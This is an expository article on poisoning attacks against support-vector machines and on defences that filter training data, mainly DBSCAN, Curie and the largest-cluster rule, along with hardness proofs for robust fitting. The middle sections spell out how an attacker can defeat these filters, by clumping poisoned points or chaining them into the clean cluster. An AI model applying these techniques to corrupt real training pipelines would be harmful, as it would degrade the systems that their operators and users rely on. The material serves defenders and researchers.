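# Defending support-vector machines against poisoned training data: density-based filtering (DBSCAN) and the hardness results

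## Support-vector machines, poisoned training data and filtering

A support-vector machine (SVM) is a method for sorting items into two classes, based on labelled examples such as emails marked as spam or legitimate. It treats each example as a point in space and places a boundary between the classes so that the empty band around the boundary is as wide as possible. A new item gets the label of the side it falls on.

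Data poisoning is an attack on a model's training examples. Many systems learn from data that outsiders supply, so an attacker can add a few well-chosen points that move the decision boundary far from where it should be. A common defence, called data sanitization, uses a filter to delete suspicious points before training. DBSCAN, a clustering method that separates dense regions from sparse ones, can serve as this filter.

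### The classifier and its margin

A linear SVM takes an item's features, a list of numbers x, and gives the item a label y of +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x + b. Training sets the weights w and the offset b. The boundary between the two labels is where w·x + b equals zero, which is a point if there is one feature, a line if there are two, and a hyperplane if there are more.

If the training classes can be separated perfectly, the hard-margin SVM uses the separating boundary with the widest margin, the empty band between the classes. It minimises ‖w‖² subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training point, and the band's width is 2/‖w‖. Standard solvers solve this problem quickly.

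Take four training points on a line, with negatives at −2 and −1 and positives at 1 and 2. The gap between the classes runs from −1 to 1, so the margin is 2 and the boundary sits at 0. Now an attacker adds one negative at 0.5. A boundary can still separate the classes, but the gap runs only from 0.5 to 1. The margin shrinks to 0.5 and the boundary moves to 0.75, so every new positive item between 0 and 0.75 gets the wrong label. (In the algebra, w rises from 1 to 4 and b falls from 0 to −3.)

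Removing the point at 0.5 repairs the damage and restores the margin to 2. If the defender instead removes the clean positive at 1, the margin is 1.5 and the boundary moves to 1.25, further from the true boundary than if the defender had done nothing. Removing any of the other three points has no effect.

Real data seldom separate so neatly. The soft-margin SVM lets points fall inside the band or on the wrong side of it, at a price called the hinge loss. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, write the quantity that training minimises as

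(λ/2)‖θ‖² + the average over all training points of max(0, 1 − y θ·x).

θ holds the weights (an extra feature fixed at 1 can stand in for the offset), and λ sets how strongly the fit favours a wide band over a low loss. A point on its proper side and outside the band has zero loss. Otherwise, the loss grows linearly and without limit as the point moves further in the wrong direction. With the example's clean boundary, a negatively labelled point at 1.5 has a loss of 2.5, and one at 10 has a loss of 11. A single mislabelled point far from the others can therefore outweigh many ordinary ones.

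An SVM can draw curved boundaries by using a kernel, a function that computes the inner product two points would have after being mapped into a higher-dimensional space. Another variant, the one-class SVM, has only one set of points and separates it from the origin. For points at 1 and 2, the band between the origin and the nearest point runs from 0 to 1, and a planted point at 0.2 cuts its width to 0.2. *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2020) treats the one-class SVM as the simplest version of the SVM, in which one class is a single point, and proves its hardness result for this version.

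### What the attacker can do

Poisoning happens at training time, whereas in an evasion attack the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters the inputs to the trained classifier.

An attacker can poison a training set by adding points or by changing the labels of existing ones. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, allow only additions because systems constantly take in new data, such as product reviews, insurance claims and user feedback. Adding data may need only a user account, whereas altering stored records requires breaking into the system. A label-flip attack changes labels but not features. An attacker can also carry one out by adding data, if they submit a typical positive example labelled as negative. Ding and colleagues point out that such an example is an outlier in the class it is labelled as, which is why outlier detection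 looks promising as a defence.

The usual measure of an attack's size is the poisoned fraction, the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. Thirty poisoned points among 1,000 clean ones give a fraction of 3%. The single poisoned point in the example above gives 25%, far more than most attackers could expect to control. Koh and colleagues keep their attacks to 3% or less because a real attacker may control only a small part of the data.

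Attacks also differ in their aims. An indiscriminate attack tries to raise the model's overall error rate, and Steinhardt and colleagues compare it to a denial-of-service attack. A targeted attack tries to make the model misclassify particular items, for instance to make a fake-news classifier accept everything from one website. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) lists examples from across supervised learning: label flips that degrade a model generally, training messages that stop a spam filter from reacting to certain keywords, and inputs built so that their internal representation in the model matches the target's. The experiments on SVMs mostly concern indiscriminate attacks.

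Defenders usually assume that the attacker knows a lot. Koh and colleagues, for example, assume the attacker knows the clean training data, the training procedure, the filter and even the test data. Few real attackers would know all of this, but security engineers have held since the nineteenth century that a system should not depend on secrecy, and Steinhardt and colleagues add that a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details. An attacker without the training data can collect a substitute set from the same source, and one with a particular target knows the relevant test items because they chose them. A defence that holds against such a well-informed attacker also holds against a weaker one, though an attack that succeeds with full knowledge might fail without it.

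### A first attack by gradient ascent

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) introduced the first gradient-based attack on SVMs. The attacker looks for the one point that, when added to the training data, most increases the hinge loss on a separate validation set. The search starts from a copy of a point in the class under attack, with its label flipped. The attacker retrains the SVM with this point included, moves the point a short step in the direction that raises the validation loss fastest, and repeats until the loss stops rising.

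The direction is hard to compute because moving the point changes the trained SVM, which in turn determines the loss. Biggio and colleagues compute it from the conditions that any optimal SVM solution must satisfy. Each training point lies on the edge of the band, violates it, or lies safely outside. As long as no point changes category, the solution shifts smoothly as the attack point moves, and a formula gives the size of the shift. The steps have to be tiny to keep the formula valid. Because the loss has many local peaks, the procedure finds a good one but not necessarily the highest. The method also works with kernels, and it still produces a point in the original feature space, which is the only place where an attacker can plant one.

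The main test used three pairs of digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits: 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. Each linear SVM learned from 100 images of 784 pixels, with another 500 for validation and roughly 2,000 test images per digit. In the runs shown in the paper, one added image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Every run began with a random label flip, so the starting error already included the flip's effect, and the rest of the increase came from optimising the image. Optimisation also straightened the foot of a mislabelled 7 until the digit resembled a 1.

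Those were illustrative single runs on small training sets, where one poisoned image already makes up 1% of the data. When Biggio and colleagues added more poisoned points and averaged over repeated draws, the error rose steadily with the amount of poison but varied a lot from run to run. They also note that the attack is limited in practice because it assumes the attacker chooses the labels. Anyone can email a spam filter's users, for example, but the users decide what to mark as spam.

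The experiment included no defence. With a linear kernel, the validation loss has no upper limit as the attack point moves outwards, so the attack needs an artificial bound on how far the point may go. This suggests that a defence might start with a simple distance check, which could catch a point that does its damage from far away.

### Filtering and robust fitting

There are two main ways to act on that idea. In robust fitting, the defender chooses which points to ignore and where to put the boundary in one optimisation. The version closest to the hard-margin SVM discards exactly z of the n points so that the rest have the widest possible margin. Trying every choice means testing five candidates in the five-point example, 75,287,520 when discarding five of 100 points, and more than 10⁵⁷ when discarding 30 of 1,000. Other robust SVMs avoid this search by changing the regularisation or the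 loss function. Ding and colleagues doubt that these suffice against an adversary who can place outliers anywhere, and say that methods with stronger guarantees tend to rely on assumptions about the data or the attacker that do not hold in practice.

Filtering makes the two decisions one at a time. The defender scores every point by how unusual it is, deletes the points with the highest scores, and trains an ordinary SVM on the rest. This takes little computation and works with any learning algorithm. But the score doesn't depend on the margin, so a filter may delete harmless points at the fringe of a class and keep harmful ones near its middle. Koh and colleagues give the usual argument for filtering, which is that poisoned points that resemble the clean data should not change the model much, so the attacker has to use points that look different. That argument is an intuition, and an attacker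 who knows the filter has an incentive to look for exceptions.

They test five standard filters. For each filter, the defender sets a threshold that removes a chosen share of each class, for example the 5% with the highest scores. The share does not depend on how many points are poisoned, so a filter set to 5% removes 5% of the data even when all of it is clean.

| Filter | Score of a point with features x and label y |
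|---|---|
| L2 (also called sphere) | Distance from x to μ_y, the centroid (average position) of the points labelled y |
| Slab | Absolute value of (μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y), which counts distance from the centroid only along the line joining the two centroids |
| Loss | Hinge loss of the point under a model trained on all the data, without filtering |
| SVD | Length of the part of x that lies outside the k main directions of the data, which a singular-value decomposition finds |
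| k-nearest-neighbour | Distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training data |

For SVD, Koh and colleagues take the smallest k that leaves about 5% of the data's squared size unexplained. For nearest neighbours they use k = 5.

In the example of five points on a line, the two clean negatives have their centroid at −1.5. Each lies 0.5 from it, while the poisoned point at 0.5 lies 2 away, so L2 would easily separate them if the defender could compute that centroid. Doing so requires knowing which points are clean. The defender can compute the centroid of all three negatives, which is about −0.83. The poisoned point lies 1.33 from it and the clean point at −2 lies 1.17 away, so the filter still removes the poisoned point first, but by a narrow margin. If the attacker adds a second negative at 0.5, the centroid moves to −0.5. The poisoned points now lie 1 away and the clean point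 at −2 lies 1.5 away, so L2 removes the clean point first.

The loss filter does worse on the same data. A boundary at 0.75 fits all five points with zero hinge loss, so the poisoned point gets the same score as the clean ones. The result of the nearest-neighbour filter (with k = 1, since the example is small) depends on whether it searches only the negatives or all the points. Among the negatives, the poisoned point is 1.5 from its nearest neighbour, compared with 1 for the clean points. Among all the points, it is only 0.5 from the positive at 1, so the filter scores it as less anomalous than either clean negative. In one dimension, the slab filter ranks the points of a class exactly as L2 does, and SVD has no remaining direction in which to detect outliers.

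Steinhardt and colleagues call a filter data-dependent if the poisoned points can influence its rule, and fixed otherwise. The filters in the table are all data-dependent in practice. A fixed version of L2 would need the true centroids, which nobody has. This "oracle" filter is still useful in analysis, because an attack that defeats it will very likely also defeat the version a defender can build.

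### What it means for a problem to be hard

No computer can try 10⁵⁷ combinations, but a cleverer method might find the answer without trying them all. Complexity theory studies when such methods exist. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate the difference with a Sudoku puzzle, which can take a long time to solve but only seconds to check. The question "Can we discard five points and be left with a margin of at least 1?" is in NP because an ordinary SVM solver can check any proposed set of five points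 in polynomial time.

A reduction is a fast translation from one problem into another that preserves the answer. If problem A reduces to problem B, then any fast method for B also gives a fast method for A. Researchers therefore show that a new problem is hard by reducing a known hard problem to it. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP reduces to it. The usual starting point for hardness proofs is 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, one is given a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or", and must decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Researchers have linked tens of thousands of problems through reductions. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), either all of them have fast solutions or none do.

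Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but the question was still open in early December 2026. In October of that year, OpenAI refuted a stronger assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some positive constant c. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm does not improve on existing algorithms for other NP-complete problems, such as the travelling salesman problem. It has had no practical effect so far because, as Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, it amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in the memory of any computer. The refutation does not affect hardness proofs that assume only P ≠ NP.

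NP-completeness also describes only the worst case. Fortnow acknowledges that P ≠ NP could be true while existing solvers work well on the problems people care about. Likewise, a hardness result for SVMs may not mean that the cases that arise in practice are hard.

When the exact optimum is too hard to compute, an approximate solution may be good enough. For the margin problem, a (1 − ε)-approximation is a solution whose margin is at least 1 − ε times the widest possible. If the best margin is 2 and ε is 0.1, any margin of 1.8 or more qualifies. A polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) finds a (1 − ε)-approximation in polynomial time for every fixed ε, but the power of n may grow as ε shrinks, as in n^(1/ε). The running time of a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) must also be polynomial in 1/ε, as in n²/ε. With n = 1,000, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 increases the number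 of steps from 10³⁰ to 10³⁰⁰ under the first formula and from 10⁷ to 10⁸ under the second.

Every FPTAS is a PTAS, so a proof that no FPTAS exists is a weaker result than a proof that no PTAS exists. Suppose a reduction from 3-SAT produces margin problems in which the best margin is slightly wider when the formula is satisfiable than when it is not, with a relative difference of about 1/n. An approximation finer than 1/n can distinguish the two cases. An FPTAS reaches that accuracy in polynomial time, because 1/ε is then only about n, so its existence would imply P = NP. A PTAS might need about nⁿ steps to reach the same accuracy, so the argument does not rule one out.

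Ruling out a PTAS requires a difference that stays fixed as the problem grows. One example, which Bill Gasarch mentions in Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book that is a sequel* (2026), is choosing the fewest nodes that together touch every link in a network where no node has more than three links. A polynomial-time algorithm that always came within a fixed factor smaller than 145/144 of the optimum would imply P = NP. In the proof by Ding and colleagues, the difference shrinks as the problem grows, so their argument rules out only an FPTAS. They call this a "fully PTAS" and describe its absence as if it ruled out a polynomial-time approximation for every fixed ε.

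## How DBSCAN is used to remove poisoned points

A defender using DBSCAN checks whether each point lies in a dense part of the data. Two published defences for SVMs use the algorithm differently. Laishram and Phoha (2016), in *Curie*, use it to group similar points, then look for points whose label does not fit their group. Ding and colleagues use it to find the main body of each class and delete everything outside it.

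### Core points, border points and clusters

DBSCAN needs a distance r and a whole number MinPts, and it divides the data into three kinds of point:

- A core point has more than MinPts points within distance r, counting itself.
- A border point is not a core point but lies within r of one.
- All other points are outliers, also known as noise.

DBSCAN forms clusters by linking every two core points that are no more than r apart. Core points connected by a chain of links belong to the same cluster, and each border point joins the cluster of a core point within r of it. Border points do not extend the chain. If a border point is within reach of two clusters, the usual algorithm assigns it to whichever cluster it finds first. The user does not set the number of clusters, and a cluster can have any shape.

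The algorithm looks up each point's neighbours within distance r. If there are too few, it provisionally marks the point as an outlier. Otherwise the point is a core point, and the algorithm starts a cluster, adds the neighbours, looks up their neighbours in turn, and continues until it runs out of core points. An outlier that a later cluster reaches becomes a border point. *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise* (Ester, Kriegel and colleagues, 1996), which introduced DBSCAN, requires at least MinPts points around a core point. Ding and colleagues require more than MinPts, so a setting of 5 in their definition is equivalent to 6 in the original.

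Suppose that the points labelled negative have a single feature. Six clean points lie at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and four poisoned points lie at 6.0, 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3. With r = 0.6 and MinPts = 2, a core point needs at least two other points within 0.6. The clean points from 0.5 to 2 have a neighbour on each side, so they are core points. Those at 0 and 2.5 have only one neighbour and are border points. The poisoned points all lie within 0.3 of each other, so all four are core points. DBSCAN therefore finds a clean cluster, a poisoned cluster and no outliers, so a defender who deleted only the outliers would remove none of the poisoned points.

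The k-nearest-neighbour filter does worse. With k = 2, the distance to the second-nearest neighbour is 0.5 or 1 for the clean points and 0.1 or 0.2 for the poisoned ones, so the poisoned points look the most normal and the filter deletes clean points first. This happens whenever the poisoned clump has more than k points. With k = 4, the fourth-nearest neighbour of each poisoned point is a clean point at least 3.5 away, and the filter finds all four poisoned points. At k = 5, the setting that Koh and colleagues use, an attacker needs six points close together to evade the filter.

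DBSCAN starts from the same measurement as the k-nearest-neighbour filter. A point has more than MinPts points within r exactly when its MinPts-th nearest neighbour is no further away than r. Deleting every point that fails this test would give the same result as that filter with k = MinPts and a threshold of r. DBSCAN also links nearby points, which lets a defender tell a small dense clump from the main body of a class.

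### Curie: looking for labels that do not fit

Laishram and Phoha assume a system that retrains periodically, such as one that recognises users by the way they walk. New examples collect in a buffer, and Curie filters the buffer before each retraining. They want to stop the gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues. They expect the attacker to hide poisoned points among normal ones, so that only the labels distinguish them. DBSCAN marked some points in their data as outliers, but those were not the poisoned ones.

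The filter has five steps:

1. Reduce the number of features with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most.
2. Run DBSCAN on the reduced features, with both classes together and without the labels.
3. Give each point an extra coordinate equal to its label (0 or 1) times a weight ω.
4. Score each point by its mean squared distance to the other points in its cluster, including the label coordinate.
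5. Convert the scores to z-scores, which count standard deviations above the mean, and delete every point with a z-score above a threshold θ.

In the experiment that varies ω, Laishram and Phoha set θ to 1.645, which cuts off the top 5% of a normal distribution. To save time, their pseudocode compares each point with ten random members of its cluster instead of all of them. It then divides the sum by the size of the whole cluster, which would give points in large clusters misleadingly low scores. Dividing by ten would give the average that the text defines.

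The weight ω has to be large enough for a wrong label to stand out. Take a poisoned point in a cluster whose clean members all have the opposite label, and let A be its mean squared distance to the other members on features alone. Each clean member adds ω² to the squared distance. Other poisoned points have the same wrong label and add nothing. If a share ρ of the points is poisoned, the label coordinate raises the mean from A to A + (1 − ρ)ω². Laishram and Phoha require the new value to be at least θ times the old one:

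A + (1 − ρ)ω² ≥ θA, and therefore ω² ≥ (θ − 1)A / (1 − ρ).

A poisoned point looks normal on its features, so the method replaces A with the average squared distance within the cluster. It then takes the largest such average over all clusters, so that one ω works for every cluster.

This is the formula at the end of their appendix. The main text and one line in the middle of the derivation have θ² − 1 instead of θ − 1. The square would be correct if θ were a ratio of ordinary distances, but Curie's scores use squared distances. With θ = 1.645 and ρ = 0.02, the appendix's formula gives a minimum ω of 0.81 times the square root of the within-cluster average, and the main text's formula gives 1.32 times. The difference hardly matters in practice, since the classifier was equally accurate at ω = 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000.

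A bigger problem is that θ has two meanings. In the derivation it is the ratio between two distances for the same point, and in the filter it is a z-score threshold. A poisoned point can therefore satisfy the ratio condition and still pass the filter. If the scores without the label coordinate have standard deviation s, and the poisoned points' scores are average before that coordinate is included, the coordinate adds ρω² to a clean point's score and (1 − ρ)ω² to a poisoned point's score. With ρ = 0.02, a poisoned point exceeds a z-score of 1.645 if ω² is at least about 1.8s. The right weight therefore depends on how much the scores vary, but the published formula uses only their average size.

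Curie also needs clusters that consist mostly of one class. If DBSCAN puts 500 points from each class into a single cluster, the label coordinate adds about ω²/2 to every score, whether or not the point's label was flipped. Laishram and Phoha's two-class test used handwritten zeros and ones, which are easy to tell apart. Where classes overlap, Curie cannot distinguish a correctly labelled point that lies among the other class from a poisoned one.

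Curie may also miss the clump at 6.0 to 6.3. If there are no positives nearby, the four poisoned points form their own cluster, and all their labels agree. Their mean squared distances are between 0.02 and 0.05, compared with 0.95 to 2.75 for the clean points, so the filter would delete them last. If the clump lies among many positives, its labels differ from those of nearby points and Curie can remove it.

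### Keeping only the largest cluster

Ding and colleagues run DBSCAN on each class separately, so that a point with a flipped label stands out in its new class instead of blending in with its old one. They keep the largest cluster in each class and delete the outliers and all smaller clusters. In the example, this rule keeps the six clean points and deletes the four poisoned ones.

The idea is that a large clean sample fills its region densely, while an attacker with few points can build only small clusters elsewhere. Ding and colleagues prove that the largest cluster is exactly the clean data under certain conditions, including that the poisoned points lie at least a minimum distance from the clean region.

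If the poisoned points lie at 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 instead, the first is only 0.5 from the clean point at 2.5. That clean point was a border point, but its new neighbours make it a core point, and the two clusters merge. The largest cluster now contains all ten points, so the filter deletes nothing. An attacker can place points further from the clean data by linking them in a chain. For example, seven poisoned points at intervals of 0.5, from 3.0 to 6.0, would all join the clean cluster.

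The rule also assumes that each class forms a single dense region. Sevens written with and without a crossbar, for example, might form separate clusters. The defender would then have to discard the smaller cluster or increase r enough to join them. With the larger r, the filter would also keep any poisoned point within that distance of a core point in either group.

### Choosing r requires the number of poisoned points

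Ding and colleagues set MinPts to 5, having found little difference between values from 3 to 10. They then adjust r until the largest cluster has n − z points, where n is the number of points and z the number of poisoned ones. The cluster can only grow as r increases, so a defender can quickly find the right value if there is one. In the example, n is 10 and z is 4, so the target is six points.

| r | Largest cluster with poison at 6.0–6.3 | Largest cluster with poison at 3.0–3.3 |
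|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | the 4 poisoned points | the 4 poisoned points |
| 0.5 | the 6 clean points | all 10 points |
| 0.6 | the 6 clean points | all 10 points |
| 3.4 | the 6 clean points | all 10 points |
| 3.5 | all 10 points | all 10 points |

With the distant poison, any r from 0.5 to just under 3.5 keeps the six clean points and removes the poison. With the nearby poison, no r does this, because the largest cluster jumps from the four poisoned points to all ten points as r increases. A defender who chooses a radius just below 0.5 keeps all the poison and deletes all the clean data, because the clean points are too far apart to form a cluster.

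The main weakness of the rule is that the defender must know z, the number of poisoned points. Researchers who poisoned the dataset themselves know this number, but a real defender rarely does. Suppose the defender facing the distant poison thinks there are only two poisoned points and aims for a cluster of eight. No cluster has exactly eight points, and a defender who accepts the first cluster with at least eight keeps all the poison.

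On a larger dataset the cluster usually grows more smoothly, so a wrong guess does less damage. If the guess is too low, r is too large and poisoned points may enter the cluster. If it is too high, the filter deletes clean points from the sparse edges of the class, possibly including the points closest to the other class, which determine where the SVM puts its boundary. The defender also needs a separate number for each class, although Ding and colleagues define z only for the training set as a whole.

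The filters that Koh and colleagues test delete a fixed share of each class, and Curie deletes points above a fixed z-score. Neither approach requires an exact count of the poisoned points. Curie's formula for ω includes the poisoned share ρ, but ω barely changes as ρ rises from 1% to 5%.

*DBSCAN Revisited, Revisited* (Schubert, Sander and colleagues, 2017), which all four inventors of DBSCAN co-wrote, recommends a smaller r, or a method that finds clusters within clusters, when the largest cluster holds more than 20% to 50% of the clustered points. By that standard, any radius chosen by the rule of Ding and colleagues is suspect, since with a poisoned fraction of 3% the rule aims for a cluster with about 97% of all points. The recommendation is for analysts who want to discover structure in their data, which is not the defender's purpose. Still, a radius that joins nearly all the points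 also ignores most of the gaps in the data, possibly including the gap between clean and poisoned points.

An older method for choosing r does not use z. Ester and colleagues compute each point's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, sort these distances from largest to smallest, and look for a bend in the curve. Points before the bend are probably noise. The bend is not always easy to find. When Schubert and colleagues drew the curve for a seven-dimensional dataset, they saw no bend at first, and a closer look suggested a value anywhere between 500 and 2,000. An attacker can also add clumps of points whose short neighbour distances would place them among the densest clean points on the curve.

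### Running time

Ester and colleagues estimated that DBSCAN takes about n log n steps on average, assuming a spatial index can find a point's neighbours in about log n steps. Gan and Tao (2015), in *DBSCAN Revisited*, point out that the worst case is n². If all the points lie within r of each other, each of the n searches returns n points.

Gan and Tao also prove that in three or more dimensions no algorithm can compute DBSCAN's clusters in n log n steps, unless a well-studied problem in geometry is much easier than experts believe. The problem is to decide whether any of a set of points lies in any of a set of balls of equal radius. They reduce it to DBSCAN by pooling the points with the balls' centres, setting r to the balls' radius, and making MinPts so small that every point is a core point. If a point and a centre are in the same cluster, a chain of steps, each no longer than r, connects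 them. Some step in the chain must go from a point to a centre, so that point lies in that centre's ball. A fast DBSCAN algorithm would therefore also solve the ball problem quickly, but experts believe that problem takes at least about n^(4/3) steps.

That belief is unproven, and similar ones have turned out to be wrong. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Williams (2026) refuted long-standing assumptions about how hard two other problems are, one about sums of three numbers and the other about shortest paths in networks.

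Gan and Tao conclude that exact DBSCAN is impractical for large datasets. Schubert and colleagues accept the proof but consider this conclusion greatly overstated. For a million points, n^(4/3) is 10⁸, while n² is 10¹², so the bound still allows large improvements over quadratic time. On the seven-dimensional dataset, they found that indexes made DBSCAN between 10 and 1,000 times faster for radii below 500. Gan and Tao had tested only radii of 5,000 and above, at which one cluster contained over 99% of the points. Schubert and colleagues consider such radii useless for cluster analysis, but a defender who wants to keep 97% or 99% of a class in one cluster needs one, so the large speed-ups may not apply to filtering.

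The SVM experiments are small enough that the amount of computation hardly matters. Ding and colleagues trained on about 1,500 synthetic points per class, so comparing every pair within each class takes just over two million distance calculations in total. The defender can store the distances and reuse them for every value of r.

For larger datasets, Gan and Tao propose an approximate version. It always links core points up to r apart and may also link some slightly further apart, within a tolerance that the user sets. The resulting clusters lie between those of exact DBSCAN at r and at the slightly larger radius. The expected running time grows in proportion to n if the number of features is fixed, but it rises steeply with that number. The method divides space into a grid, and Schubert and colleagues note that with a tolerance of 0.001 the number of neighbouring cells to consider can in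 theory reach 1000^(d−1) for d features. Among the real datasets in Ding and colleagues' experiments, the one with the fewest features has 16, which gives up to 10⁴⁵ cells.

### Distances in high dimension and in kernel space

With many features, r is also harder to choose because distances between points become more alike. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and two random points in a 784-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 are about 11.4 apart on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.24. A radius of 10 would leave nearly every point isolated, and a radius of 13 would join them all. Real images are far from random and their distances vary more, but Schubert and colleagues warn that the problem affects DBSCAN whatever index it uses. Curie's PCA step helps by reducing the number of dimensions before clustering.

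Common advice on MinPts also depends on the number of features. One rule that Schubert and colleagues cite sets it to twice that number, which would mean 224 instead of 5 for the 112-feature mushroom dataset of Ding and colleagues. A higher value makes it harder for an attacker to build a chain of core points, but also harder for sparse clean regions to stay in the cluster.

A defender who trains an SVM with a kernel has to decide where to measure distances. Ding and colleagues always filter in the original input space, even when they then train with the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), where γ is a positive constant. The squared distance between two points in the space of this kernel is

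2 − 2 exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²),

which increases whenever the ordinary distance does. DBSCAN only uses the information about which pairs are within the chosen radius. Every radius in the input space therefore has a counterpart in the kernel space that produces exactly the same clusters, and adjusting r to reach n − z points gives the same result in either space.

Other filters and kernels do not have this property. Curie averages squared distances, which cannot exceed 2 in the RBF space, so faraway points would add less to the average. With the kernel (x·x′)² and a single feature, the points −2 and 2 coincide in kernel space although they are 4 apart in the input space. A filter in the input space could fail to count them as neighbours even though they are identical to the SVM.

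### Faster versions for data of low intrinsic dimension

Data with many features often vary in only a few independent ways. The doubling dimension measures this. It is the smallest number D such that, for any ball, 2^D balls of half its radius can cover the points inside it. Points spread evenly over a flat sheet have a low doubling dimension even if the sheet lies in a 100-dimensional space.

*On Metric DBSCAN with Low Doubling Dimension* (Ding and Yang, 2020) uses this property to speed up the neighbour search. Mo, Song and Ding (2024), in *Towards Metric DBSCAN*, point out that the earlier method needs an estimate of the number of outliers and can still take n² steps. Their algorithm assumes a low doubling dimension only for the points in clusters. The outliers can lie anywhere, and Mo and colleagues mention attackers as one reason to allow this.

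The algorithm picks a starting point as the first centre and keeps adding the point furthest from all centres until every point is within r/2 of a centre. Each point joins the group of its nearest centre. Two points in the same group are at most r apart, so if a group is big enough, all its members are core points and need no further check. To check the remaining points, the algorithm searches only nearby groups. It then merges two groups if a core point in one is within r of a core point in the other, using a tree structure to find the closest pair quickly.

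If the doubling dimension and the range of distances stay fixed, the running time is proportional to n times the number of outliers, so it is linear in n only while the number of outliers stays constant. If an attacker supplies 3% of a growing dataset as scattered points, the running time grows with n² again. DBSCAN does not classify clumps of poisoned points as outliers, so the low-dimension assumption must hold for them too.

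In the experiments, the exact algorithm took less than 1% as long as the original DBSCAN on news texts, and about half as long on colour photographs. Finding the centres took between 64% and 99% of its running time, but a defender can find them once, for the smallest plausible radius, and reuse them for all larger ones. This helps when applying the rule of Ding and colleagues, which requires trying many values of the radius r.

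Mo and colleagues measured speed and clustering quality, but not how well the algorithm removes poisoned points. On a set of MNIST images, exact DBSCAN scored only 0.25 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means the clusters match the digits perfectly and 0 is the score expected by chance. A score this low can mean that clusters mix several digits, which would undermine Curie, or that digits are split across several clusters, which would make the largest-cluster rule delete clean data.

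## Proofs that the best robust fit is hard to find

In the robust-fitting problem that Ding and colleagues call SVM with outliers, the defender looks for the z points, out of n, whose removal leaves the widest possible margin. DBSCAN, by contrast, chooses which points to delete without considering the margin.

With 1,000 points and z = 30, a computer that trained a billion SVMs a second would need nearly 10⁴¹ years to try all the choices.

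If the data have few features, a defender can search for the best fit exhaustively. In d dimensions, d + 1 points are enough to determine the widest band, so the defender can compute the band for every group of up to d + 1 points and keep it as a candidate if no more than z points violate it. With 1,000 points, there are about 167 million groups for two features, which is feasible, but more than 10³⁶ for 16 features. A hardness proof therefore has to use data whose dimension grows with the size of the problem.

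### From a formula to a set of points

Ding and colleagues prove that SVM with outliers is NP-complete and has no FPTAS unless P = NP. They work with the one-class version, in which the margin is the distance from the origin to the convex hull of the kept points (the smallest convex shape that contains them).

The reduction starts from a 3-SAT formula with l variables, u₁ to u_l, and m clauses. It places points in l + 1 dimensions, where eᵢ is the point with 1 in coordinate i and 0 everywhere else:

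- For each of the l + 1 coordinates, there are two points, eᵢ and −eᵢ.
- For each clause there is one point q. Its coordinate i is α if the clause contains uᵢ, −α if it contains not-uᵢ, and 0 if it contains neither. Its last coordinate is always 3α. The constant α can be any number above 1/2.
- The number of discards, z, is l + 1.

The origin lies halfway between eᵢ and −eᵢ, so no hyperplane can separate it from both. The defender therefore has to discard at least one point from each of the l + 1 pairs. That uses up all the discards, so the defender discards exactly one point from each pair and keeps every clause point. In the first l pairs, keeping eᵢ represents setting uᵢ to true, and keeping −eᵢ represents setting it to false; the last pair represents no variable.

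The average t of the unit points the defender keeps is always 1/√(l + 1) from the origin, whichever points those are, and the margin can't exceed that distance. The margin equals that distance only if every clause point lies at least that far from the origin in the direction of t.

Suppose the defender keeps e_(l+1), and the chosen assignment makes T of a clause's three literals true (a literal is a variable or its negation). Each true literal adds α, each false one subtracts α, and the last coordinate adds 3α, for a total of 2αT. The clause point therefore lies 2αT/√(l + 1) out in the direction of t. With at least one true literal this is far enough, because α is above 1/2. With none it is zero, so q and t are at right angles as seen from the origin. The convex hull contains the line segment from q to t, and that segment passes within

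‖q‖‖t‖ / √(‖q‖² + ‖t‖²)

of the origin, which is less than ‖t‖. A single unsatisfied clause therefore narrows the margin.

The published proof omits the case where the defender discards e_(l+1) and keeps −e_(l+1). The last coordinate then subtracts 3α, and the total becomes 2α(T − 3), which is never positive. The angle between q and t is therefore at least 90°, so the segment passes at least as close to the origin as before and the same bound holds. Thus the margin 1/√(l + 1) can be achieved exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, and a fast algorithm for SVM with outliers would solve 3-SAT.

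The argument extends to two classes if the second class consists of z + 1 copies of the origin, which is too many to discard entirely. Ding and colleagues expect the soft-margin problem to be at least as hard because it is more complicated, but they don't prove it.

### A worked example with one clause

The formula with the single clause (u₁ or not-u₂ or u₃) has three variables, so the points have four coordinates. With α = 1, there are eight unit points and a ninth point, q = (1, −1, 1, 3). The defender must discard four of the nine. The exact margins below come from solving the one-class SVM, which minimises ‖w‖² subject to w·x ≥ 1 for every kept point and has a margin of 1/‖w‖.

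| Unit points kept | Assignment | Best w | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁, e₂, −e₃, e₄ | u₁ and u₂ true, u₃ false: satisfies the clause | (1, 1, −1, 1) | 0.5 |
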